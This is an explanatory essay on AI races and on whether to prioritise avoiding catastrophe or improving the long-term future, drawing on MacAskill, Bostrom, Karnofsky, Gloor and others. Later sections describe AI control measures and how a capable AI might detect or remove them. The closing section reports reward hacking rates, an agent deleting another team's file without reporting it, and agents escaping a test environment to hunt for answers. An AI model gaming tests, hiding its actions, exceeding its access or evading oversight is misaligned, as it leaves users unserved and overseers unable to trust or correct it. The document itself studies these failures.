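Settling space could have a similar effect. MacAskill estimates that the sun emits enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies within reach. If the first to arrive at a star system owned it and could easily defend it, whoever was strongest at the time of launch might keep most of the resources indefinitely.

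Being the fastest is a poor reason to trust a developer with that much power. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, when teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins. A leader who skipped precautions to save time may well skip consultation for the same reason. MacAskill adds that people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and that a dictator need never listen to an opposing argument. A careful and well-meaning developer might win instead, and people who favour racing usually have a particular one in mind. But even that developer can consult others only if its lead is large enough to give it time.

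### Protections that few people demand

A developer short of time is likely to keep precautions that customers or governments insist on and cut those with few defenders. Protections for the welfare of digital minds (AI systems whose lives could go well or badly for them) are obvious candidates for cutting. *Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* warns that developers in an arms race may find they can't spare the resources to treat digital minds decently.

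Nobody knows whether any AI system can suffer. If some can, neglecting their welfare could soon harm a very large number of them. The human population grows by about 1 percent a year, while digital minds might double in number within days if there were enough hardware. Even doubling every week would increase their number a thousandfold in ten weeks. *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* suggests that they could eventually far outnumber biological minds, and calls the field extremely neglected. Experts interviewed for *Digital minds governance* described AI welfare as an issue with very little political prominence that neither left nor right particularly favours or opposes. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik fears that profit and power will take precedence over pity.

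Competition may also influence which beings come into existence. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* considers the objection that racing developers will build in features suggestive of moral status exactly when those features make a system more capable. The ability to keep learning during use may be one such feature. If the objection is right, nobody would be choosing how many of these beings to create with the beings' own interests in mind.

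Commercial pressure affects even a company that takes AI welfare seriously. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants its AI model Claude to have, describes commercial success as central to the company's mission. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that commercial pressure shaped Claude's development, and apologises for any unnecessary harm to Claude if Claude has interests that matter morally. Safety pledges have far more supporters than AI welfare does, but when Anthropic revised its safety policy in early 2026, critics saw competition overriding principle, according to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (2026).

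*Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* tends to favour a later and slower arrival of digital minds, because laws, institutions and the science of AI welfare are so far from ready. It also recognises an advantage in their arriving early, while computing power is scarce. There would be fewer of them, so people could learn from mistakes that harmed fewer beings.

### Karnofsky's ranking of transitions

In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Karnofsky ranks four ways in which the world might pass into an age of advanced AI, from worst to best:

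1. **Misaligned AI.** AI systems pursue objectives of their own throughout space. They push people aside, or kill them if they get in the way.
2. **Adversarial technological maturity.** AI systems do what people want, but rival countries or coalitions hurry to multiply and expand through space before the others can.
3. **Negotiation and governance.** Countries plan ahead and agree on limits, such as how many digital people each may create and which region of space they may occupy.
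4. **Reflection.** The world puts off every irreversible step while people work out together what they want from the future.

Misaligned AI ranks last because it could destroy everything humans value. Adversarial technological maturity is next-worst because the fastest and least careful groups could soon outnumber everyone else and decide the future of the galaxy. It might also lead to war or to permanent rule by one person and their copies, and countries that feared such an outcome might attack early to prevent it. Negotiation removes much of that pressure, but some bargains are far more just than others. Reflection lets people look for the fairest compromise before they commit to one, though Karnofsky is unsure whether it would lead to a good result.

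Solving the technical problem of alignment moves the world only from the first item to the second. The three items after the first generally count as survival, so they differ mostly in F. But the order isn't absolute. Karnofsky notes that adversarial technological maturity could be worse than misaligned AI if it gave power to people who deliberately inflict suffering.

### Does competition ever let up?

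Karnofsky's second item is competition that continues after the race to build AI has ended. If it never stopped, it might eventually eliminate anything that didn't help its owner compete. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* discusses this fear. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, according to Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*.

Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off by their own standards. For example, two civilisations might waste whole star systems in a rush to claim the next ones. Both would prefer to go slower, so an agreement could help both, and Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make many such agreements possible.

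Some values may be at a disadvantage in competition. A common reply, which Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption, is that good agents can copy whatever works for bad ones. An AI that wants only paperclips and an AI that wants happy lives could gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they finally use them. Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. Nobody can bargain with it to consume less, because consumption is its goal. Good agents might also lose ground because they stop to think, protect frail humans or refuse to lie.

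Carl Shulman examined a similar contest in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) and concluded that good values are almost no handicap. A self-copying spacecraft must already carry a huge store of data. An instruction to create happy lives later might add a billionth to that store and slow the craft by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, less than the variation due to chance. The expansion of the universe puts everything beyond a few billion light-years out of reach, so the delay could not build up until it became decisive, as it eventually would in unlimited space. Error-correcting codes can also keep the instruction intact through many generations of copying.

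The happy civilisation would also burn resources for speed wherever that let it claim more than it spent, and would stop doing so as the reachable universe filled up. Shulman thinks it would be almost exactly as competitive as the locusts, and that an even split without waste could be half as good as having the whole universe. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this could work, but would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another commenter pointed out that programming patience into a spacecraft is a different problem from finding a patient human.

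Shulman's numbers are evidence against the worry that good values are a large competitive disadvantage. They are weaker evidence against the worry about war, because an agent that wants to keep its resources must also be able to defend them. Carlsmith is surprised at how confidently people assume that defenders will have the advantage in space. One commenter on the talk put the chance that they will at about 80 percent, and estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose roughly 20 percent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith also doubts that a world of locusts would be entirely worthless, since they would need great intelligence and might be conscious. He still thinks the best futures would require people to restrain such competitors, and worries that the power to do so could produce tyranny or stagnation.

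If Shulman is right, the earlier race on Earth matters more. Spacecraft that can carry good values using few resources and without error can carry bad values just as well. The outcome then depends heavily on which values people hold when they launch, and a hurried race to build AI is a bad way to choose those values.

### When slowing down serves both aims

Slowing a race can therefore raise both factors in V = S × F. If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, V is 0.08. If a slower race raised S to 0.85 and F to 0.12, V would rise to 0.102. The gain in survival alone would raise V only to 0.085, so judging the slowdown purely by its effect on survival would miss more than three quarters of its value. Delay also loses some value, but the loss may be tiny over the very long run. Christiano guesses that each year of waiting to settle space loses about a billionth of the future's value.

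The benefit of a slowdown depends on who slows down and how. Tomasik warns that if only thoughtful actors slow down, they become less likely to win. But he guesses that if the United States slowed and China did not, the effect on who leads would matter much less than the effect on the global pace. A slowdown can also raise S while lowering F if one government enforces it with surveillance that it never gives up.

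The two aims may not coincide for long. *Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* notes that caution currently serves both human safety and the welfare of AI systems, but people who care about AI welfare will lose this leverage once AI is safe for humans. Until then, a foundation that puts survival first and one that puts the quality of the future first both have good reason to fund the same agreement to slow down, provided it binds every serious competitor and doesn't leave one of them permanently in charge.

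## How much value is at stake at each end

Slowing every competitor may help both to avoid catastrophe and to secure the best outcome, but many safety projects help mainly with one. Choosing between those projects depends partly on how much value the world could lose in a catastrophe and how much it could lose by surviving into a mediocre future.

### Bostrom's case for survival

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with the loss from delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

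Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians who want as much total wellbeing as possible should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", rather than racing ahead. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Ten million years is only 1 percent of a billion, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

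Many other moral views support the same conclusion if they add up value across people and don't heavily discount the future. The conclusion is less clear for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty and disease. If advanced technology might let people alive today live long enough to enjoy the settled universe, someone with this view would also want the technology soon and would have to weigh speed against safety.

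Bostrom later turned his conclusion into Maxipok, the rule of thumb that people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that this doesn't follow. Bostrom had shown that the long-run future matters enormously, but preventing a catastrophe is only one way to improve it. Beckstead called any lasting shift in how the future unfolds a "trajectory change". The US Constitution is an example, since its drafters could easily have written it differently and it is now hard to change.

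Bostrom replied that permanent confinement to a radically worse future already counts as an existential catastrophe. He added that the concept is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between, and that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best path over time. But he accepted that global values and coordination might vary by degrees, and that the value of the future might vary by degrees with them.

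### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Maxipok rests on an assumption that MacAskill and Assadi (2026) call "Dichotomy" in *Beyond Existential Risk*. This is the idea that possible futures cluster tightly around two levels of value, one near zero and one very high, and that nothing we do can move them outside those clusters. If that is true, almost the only way to improve the long-run future is to make the high cluster more likely.

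To test this, they split the effect of an action into two parts. Let S₀ and F₀ be the survival probability and flourishing without the action, and S₁ and F₁ the same quantities with it. Then

change in V = (S₁ − S₀) × F₀ + S₁ × (F₁ − F₀).

The first term, existential impact, comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, trajectory impact, comes from changing the value of the futures in which people survive. Maxipok is a safe guide if, in the decisions that matter most, the best actions overall are always close to the best when judged on existential impact alone.

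Existential impact and trajectory impact can conflict. Suppose terrorists could soon use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 percent. A strong world government would reduce the risk to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 percent less valuable at all later times. If a surviving future without this government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without it and 0.95 with it. The existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. Someone following Maxipok would choose the world government, although it makes the future worse in expectation.

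The result reverses if the risk is 20 percent, because the same government would then raise the expected value from 0.8 to 0.95. Such a government is worth having whenever the risk it removes is larger than the share of value it destroys. Someone who thinks an AI race has a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe could therefore reject Maxipok and still accept a good deal of authoritarian control to stop the race. The example also depends on the damage being permanent. If the government fell after a century and left no lasting effects, the loss would be negligible on Bostrom's timescale.

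Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so one exception doesn't refute it. How often it misleads people depends on how close Dichotomy is to the truth.

### Three defences of Dichotomy

**Good civilisations might keep improving.** A society good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value might keep learning and correcting its mistakes until it achieved 90 percent. One reason to expect this is that people's desire for more personal comfort fades as they get richer, while their wish to do good may not. Suppose someone gets ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x on themselves and 0.001y from spending y on doing good. They will spend their first 1,000 on themselves and everything beyond that on doing good. So even someone who cares only slightly about morality would spend half of a fortune of 2,000 on doing good, and 99.9 percent of a fortune of a million.

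MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wishes don't fade. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as others collect stamps. If many people each want to be the richest, they could use any amount of wealth competing. People may also be wrong about what is good and, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to their god. A permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care. Dichotomy requires convergence to be close to certain, and these possibilities challenge that without showing that convergence is unlikely.

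**Value might have a ceiling.** MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, at peace, with nature restored and very little suffering among animals or digital minds. Few people would swap this for a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something even better. This suggests the utopia already has a large share of the greatest possible value. One formula with this property is 1 − e^(−3W), where W is the amount of wellbeing and one common-sense utopia counts as 1. One utopia is then worth 0.95, and a billion are worth just under 1.

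However, the ceiling on value has to be low enough that most good futures come close to it and high enough that the world is still far below it. If the world were already close to the ceiling, survival would not protect any vast future value.

Suffering is a more serious problem for this defence. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, so badness may have no limit even if goodness does. People could eventually reach about 10²² star systems. If a common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can be, a future that used all those systems to produce suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who thought the chance of that was more than one in 10²² would have to conclude that human survival is bad in expectation, contrary to what Maxipok assumes.

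**The best use of resources might be far better than any other.** MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If only pleasure matters, valorium is whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If ordinary good uses of resources are on average less than a thousandth as valuable as valorium, a future without it is worth almost nothing by comparison.

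The comparison has to be with things future people are likely to make. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that doesn't show that what people make will be. Nearly all arrangements also fail to be working cars, yet car factories reliably produce cars.

The evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too.

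MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by a neutral life for the rest of the ten years. Three days is slightly less than a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option implicitly denies that the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. But people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

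### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, its supporters may not control everything. If they hold 30 percent of the resources in space and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 0.3. Other divisions would make it worth other amounts, and there is no reason to expect only extremes. Helping people with better values gain a slightly larger share when settlement begins would then raise F slightly without preventing any catastrophe.

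The total value of a surviving future would depend on the values people took with them into space, even if that future were divided among thousands of small, independent territories. With that many territories, the differences might average out, so that most surviving futures contain a similar mix and have a similar total value. But Dichotomy would also require that nobody can change what those futures have in common.

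Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who thinks Dichotomy has a 50 percent chance of being true, and expects a wide spread of values if it is false, should give the middle of the range a substantial probability. This might not matter if far more were at stake when Dichotomy is true. For example, if there is a 90 percent chance that the best uses of resources are 10 times as good as ordinary ones, and a 10 percent chance that they are 1,000 times as good, the expected multiple is 109, of which 100 comes from the less likely view.

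But the same reasoning supports even more extreme views. Shifting one percentage point of probability to a multiple of 100,000 adds about 1,000 to the expected multiple, and a small chance of a multiple of ten billion would add far more. The calculation also requires a common unit for comparing value across rival moral theories, and philosophers don't agree on one. MacAskill and Assadi therefore reject this way of defending Dichotomy.

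The arguments against Maxipok work best against its strict version. A weaker claim is that most lasting mistakes would leave the world with less than a tenth of the value it could have had. If those mistakes count as catastrophes, people following Maxipok already have a reason to prevent them, and Maxipok could remain a useful guide in most cases.

### A narrow target

In the Better Futures essays, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a wonderful society could miss most of what was possible. They point out that the present world looks deeply flawed from almost any moral viewpoint. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year, environmentalists see the destruction of species, and many religious people see a world that mostly follows the wrong faith. Even if only one of these groups is right, a society can contain an enormous moral failure that most of its members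 don't recognise.

A common-sense utopia might contain one too. Its citizens might own digital minds that no one should own. They might fill the world with blissful beings that have no knowledge or friendships, which would be a terrible waste if those things matter. If only pleasure matters, it could be just as wasteful to fill the world with rich, striving human lives. And if they stayed in one solar system, they might miss out on a flourishing galaxy worth billions of times as much.

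Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of many such factors. If four factors score 1 and a fifth scores 0.1, the product is 0.1, although the average is 0.82. Multiplication makes sense for whether the future's inhabitants are conscious, because nothing else may matter much if they aren't, but it makes less sense for the quality of their art. How the factors combine is crucial because near-best futures are much easier to reach if most flaws subtract from value instead of multiplying it by a fraction.

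Valuing common-sense utopia at 0.1 also uncomfortably implies that an 11 percent chance of the best future and an 89 percent chance of extinction would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. They add that a gamble can be better in this sense and still be wrong to take, for instance because it puts other people at huge risk. Readers who can't accept that the gamble is better at all have a good reason to choose a higher F.

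With the starting figures of S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, MacAskill compares what would happen if people completely solved each problem. Perfect survival would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to V, and perfect flourishing would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The same calculation gives very different answers for people with other expectations:

| S | F | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Second gain divided by first |
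|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Achieving perfect flourishing would gain more than guaranteeing survival whenever F is lower than S. Someone who thinks AI takeover is likely, but trusts survivors to build a good world, will therefore see more to gain from guaranteeing survival.

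MacAskill adds that the gain from survival may be smaller than in the table. A world that barely escapes extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated or fragile, so its future may be worse than average. If the futures saved from extinction were worth 0.05 on average, raising the chance of survival to 100% would add only 0.01 in the first row.

These figures measure room for improvement, not priority. No foundation can achieve perfect flourishing, because that would mean getting a one-in-ten-thousand result every time.

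A foundation needs to know what its next grant would change. When S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, raising F by one percentage point adds eight times as much value as raising S by one point. Spending on survival would still be the better investment if it raised S by more than eight times as many points as the same money would raise F. MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

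### Whether AI takeover counts as survival

The comparison also depends on what people mean by survival. If AI systems kill everyone and build their own civilisation, humans are extinct but intelligent life from Earth is not.

This caused confusion in Toby Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), an online debate about whether to prevent extinction or improve the futures in which "we" survive. Tremlett, the organiser, had defined "we" as all intelligent life originating on Earth. On that definition, Owen Cotton-Barratt classed almost all existential risk from AI as a threat to the quality of the future, and saw literal extinction mainly as a risk from war. William Kiely objected that the definition completely changed the ordinary meaning of the question. Tremlett then suggested counting an AI takeover as extinction if the AI had no moral value. Cotton-Barratt replied that people with different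 values might then keep disagreeing about what counts as extinction.

Whether an AI takeover counts as catastrophe or survival doesn't change the value of the future, but it can greatly change the comparison between S and F. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out, a 16 percent chance of a worthless AI takeover, and an 80 percent chance of a future worth 0.1 on average. V is 0.08 under either label. If the takeover counts as catastrophe, S is 0.8, F is 0.1, and perfect flourishing adds 36 times as much value as perfect survival. If it counts as survival, S rises to 0.96, F falls to about 0.083, and the ratio becomes 264. Replacing the takeover with a future worth 0.1 would add 0.016 in both cases. A team working on AI control should therefore judge its work by the value it protects, whether that work is classed as improving survival or flourishing.

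Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, calls an AI takeover a "catastrophe of replacement". It might kill eight billion people, he argues, but the AI systems could still settle space, so Bostrom's argument about vast numbers of future lives wouldn't apply. Barnett would instead weigh the danger to people now alive against the lives that faster medical progress could save. He would accept a one-year delay to lower extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to lower it by one point, because nearly a billion people who could have been saved might die in the meantime. Bostrom's figures would justify a delay of ten million years for the same one-point reduction.

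The long-run stakes can be ignored on these grounds only if the AI civilisation would be almost exactly as valuable as the one it replaced. If it were worth even 1 percent less, the loss on Bostrom's scale would equal about ten million years of delay. Barnett replies that opponents of faster AI must show that delay would permanently improve the future rather than just postpone the same AI-controlled world. The question of whether people can change the outcome applies equally to most work on F.

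### Futures far below zero

Bostrom and MacAskill mainly compare worthless futures with good ones. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that some futures could be far worse than extinction, just as some fates are worse than death for an individual. They define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far.

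A future can meet that definition and still be mostly happy. If 10²³ people lived and one in a million suffered terribly, the victims would outnumber all the humans who have ever lived by roughly a million to one. Sotala and Gloor distinguish this kind of future from one in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones across all of time, which classical utilitarians would also consider worse than extinction.

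Under classical utilitarianism, 10²⁰ miserable lives are exactly as bad as 10²⁰ happy lives are good, so a large enough amount of happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering. Some people give suffering more weight because they think the worst-off always have the strongest claim to help, or that making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people. Others hold that no amount of pleasure can make up for torture. In some Buddhist and Epicurean traditions, happiness is just the absence of suffering, so creating more happy beings has no value in itself.

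A small change in weighting can reverse the priorities. Suppose that, on average, surviving futures contain goods worth 0.11 and suffering worth −0.01 when the two count equally, which makes F 0.10. If suffering counts w times as much, then

F = 0.11 − 0.01w.

At w = 10, F is only 0.01. With S at 0.8, guaranteeing survival would add 0.002 to V, while removing all the suffering would add 0.08. At w = 20, F is −0.09, so increasing the chance of survival lowers the expected value of the future.

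MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. He still suspects that work to capture the upside generally has higher priority, because he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create great harm, and because s-risks are hard to reduce. But as the example shows, a weight of 10 can make survival look almost unimportant if suffering is common enough, so the disagreement is partly about what futures will contain.

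Defenders of a symmetric view can explain away some of the intuition that pain matters more. MacAskill and Assadi note that humans feel terrible pain more easily than great joy because an injury can end an animal's chance to reproduce within minutes, while nothing can improve that chance as much as quickly. Other beings might have joys as intense as our worst pains. Sotala and Gloor also acknowledge that philosophers have found it remarkably hard to build a consistent theory from the idea that creating happy people is neutral. Some versions avoid the difficulty, but they imply that a new life is at best neutral, and only if it contains no suffering or frustrated desires.

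Survival could still be bad on a symmetric view, which weights suffering and happiness equally. Charlie Harrison warned in Tremlett's thread that the future could be very bad if people treat digital minds as they now treat livestock. If such minds greatly outnumbered everyone else, F could be negative.

### A race that never ends

S in the formula is the chance of getting through one dangerous period. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works out what happens if the danger continues. He starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

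(1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + (1 − r)³v + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20 percent, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1 percent, the future is worth 999.

If people reduce the risk in the present century by a fraction f but can't affect later risk, they raise the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus the value of the uncertain future beyond it, which comes to v/r in total. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or fv. Halving the risk is worth half a century's value, whether it falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. In this model, people who expect high risk in every century have no more reason to reduce this century's risk than people who expect low risk, and they gain less from each percentage point of reduction.

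Growth raises these figures, but not enormously while risk stays high. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, a 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk is worth 4.5v.

Reducing risk is much more valuable if the danger will soon pass. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century during a dangerous period and 0.1 percent afterwards. Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. He compares a person who has a 20 percent daily chance of dying this weekend with one who has the same daily chance all year. The first should spend a great deal on staying alive, while the second is almost certain to die whatever happens today and might do better to enjoy the time left.

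A technology race could resemble the second case if each new generation of systems started another dangerous contest. Suppose each round lasts ten years and carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. If the race never ends, the future is worth four rounds, and halving the risk in the present round adds only half a round. An agreement that ended the race after this round and cut later risk to 0.1 percent per decade would raise that value from four rounds to 800. In this model, releasing one generation of AI safely would therefore achieve little if developers then resumed racing.

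If the danger never ends, work on F is also worth less, because less of the improved future is likely to happen. Making every round 10 percent better, including the present one, is worth 0.4 rounds if the race never ends and 80 rounds if it ends after this one.

Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will make the world safe soon enough. But he leaves aside what may be the most important possibility for the AI race, that advanced AI will itself end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every risk. Such an entity could also greatly reduce the quality of the future. If it ended the race after this round but destroyed 90 percent of the value of every later one, the future would still be worth about 81 rounds, roughly twenty times as much as endless racing. But if the race would end just one round later without the entity,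 the future without it would be worth about 641 rounds, and accepting the entity would be a terrible mistake.

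## Which aim is easier to achieve under time pressure

With the starting figures, a one-point change in F is worth as much as an eight-point change in S, but that matters little if a year of work barely changes F. How much people can achieve before a race ends depends on how large the target is, whether anyone can measure failure, how much the work slows a developer down, and whether its effects last.

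### Steering around the worst outcomes

Lukas Gloor's *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016) argues that avoiding a few terrible outcomes may be much easier than reaching one particular good one. According to Gloor, the only safe route to a flourishing utopia requires several successes. The right people must build the AI that gains a decisive lead, and they must work out what good values are and how to put them into a machine. They may also have to settle how the AI should make decisions and protect it from failures that are hard to foresee. If these were four independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, all four would succeed only 24 percent of the time.

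People may be able to limit the damage even if most of those steps fail. Gloor therefore recommends fail-safe measures, which are precautions that make the result less bad if the main plan fails. In *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, Tobias Baumann suggests using many at once. If five independent safeguards each had only a 30 percent chance of working, at least one would work 83 percent of the time. Baumann doubts that this approach could give an AI good values, but thinks it might block a few specific kinds of behaviour.

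Real safeguards would not be independent, because an AI clever enough to get around one could probably get around others. An AI also has a reason to remove anything that interferes with its goals, which Baumann calls the crux of the matter. Gloor and Baumann propose measures such as these:

| Measure | How it would limit the damage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Backup goal | The AI switches to a simpler, more cautious goal if its main one fails a safety check | People must agree on what counts as failure, and the switch must happen at the right time |
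| Dummy goal | Early test systems pursue a harmless goal, in case one unexpectedly becomes very powerful | The goal must be simple enough to be safe but hard enough to test the system |
| Tripwire | Testers offer the AI a tempting chance to do something forbidden, such as gaining power by extortion, and shut it down if it accepts | A very capable AI might recognise the trap |
| Extra team of critics | One team of AIs proposes plans, a second looks for flaws, and a third argues that a plan would cause vast suffering | A human judge has to follow the arguments |
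| Suffering detector | A separate AI blocks actions likely to cause great suffering | Nobody has a precise technical definition of suffering |

Baumann warns that many of these ideas, perhaps all of them, may prove infeasible.

Gloor also suggests concentrating on the kinds of AI whose failures would cause the most suffering. An AI whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would use almost all its resources to make them, whereas an AI whose only goal was to protect a single paperclip would have resources left for other projects, such as simulating evolution in enough detail that the simulated animals suffer. Gloor thought in 2016 that systems trained purely to maximise a reward signal might resemble the second kind.

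Fail-safe research has an advantage in a race. It needs only enough control over an AI to avoid the worst results, so researchers can apply it to whichever design seems likely to win. A researcher who wants full control over an AI's values may have to give up on a design that is powerful but hard to control.

The argument is weaker for ordinary catastrophes, which cover far more of the possible outcomes. In the Arbital wiki article *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it, so designers can only try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. He thinks outcomes worse than extinction are a much smaller set, because an AI would have to single out particular terrible states of the world, so designers can try to stay well away from them.

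In Gloor's examples, an AI with no interest in suffering might still cause it on a huge scale by running worker programs that can feel pain, or by fighting another AI for resources. The worst outcomes are much harder to avoid if they are a common side effect of pursuing ambitious goals than if they arise only when an AI aims at them.

### The danger of almost succeeding

An AI that almost shares human values could produce a worse future than one that ignores them. Gloor calls this a near miss. For example, if developers asked an AI to fill space with happy people, it might misunderstand what makes a mind happy and create vast numbers of people with severe depression. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have no such reason to create people.

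Tomasik, whom Gloor credits with the central idea behind fail-safe work, describes a more extreme case in which developers encode human values perfectly, but an error turns a plus sign into a minus sign. The more accurately they have described what people want, the more precisely the AI can bring about the opposite. Tomasik compares this to a mistake in Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. A staff member meant to warn colleagues that an email from hackers was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate" and told them the campaign chairman should change his password immediately. A correct answer or gibberish would have done no harm.

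Near-miss risk is close to zero if nobody does alignment research, because the AI then isn't aimed at anything like human values. It is zero if alignment succeeds completely, so it must peak somewhere in between. A developer in a race may well run out of time near that peak. Nobody knows whether today's research has passed it, so a little more alignment work could raise or lower near-miss risk.

But near misses are only one source of suffering. Tomasik notes that an AI with roughly human values might at least refuse to create the most extreme agony, while a paperclip-making AI would simulate tortured creatures whenever that was useful. Tomasik does not think it is obvious which AI would cause more suffering overall.

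Yudkowsky's separation principle is a response to near misses. Let V stand for everything that people value. An AI that maximises V is only one flipped sign away from an AI that minimises it, and a blackmailer could use the worst state according to V as a threat. One possible fix is to add a second term, W, which treats some meaningless event, such as a certain string of characters appearing on a piece of paper, as the worst thing imaginable. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with pieces of paper instead of torture. But Yudkowsky expects that an AI able to revise its own goals would delete W because it served no other purpose.

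Yudkowsky prefers early systems that never represent human values in full. They would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects their operators had not approved. Trainers would also give death and all fates worse than death the same "bad" label. Flipping the sign of such a system's goals would not point it towards anything worse than extinction.

Two comments on the article identify problems with this plan. An AI forced to choose between extinction and something worse would have no preference. It also seems hard to learn what people value without learning what they hate, since valuing something means preferring it to an alternative. The second problem is more pressing with modern language models, because training on enormous amounts of human writing already gives them a great deal of information about what people dread. Designers can't easily keep that information out of a system, though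 they can still try to keep it out of the system's goals.

The principle also conflicts with the most direct way of pursuing a near-best future, which is to have an AI learn everything people care about and act on it. Yudkowsky advises against giving an early system that aim. Developers could try it later, with more time and better tools, but a race may lead them to give a system great power before they have either.

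### Measuring failure

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) says, "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." Researchers can measure some of the behaviour that might lead to catastrophe, such as reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job properly.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which it cheats. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The rates in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's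 Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs.

Cheating of this kind can have serious consequences outside a test. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Even the best score in the tracker would mean many failures over a large number of runs. If an agent cheats in 0.8 percent of runs and the runs are independent, it has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs. Agents in teams may also behave much worse than agents on their own. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing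 a teammate do it, and 94 percent cheated if they saw that the teammate's solution had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's solution, 34 percent still cheated.

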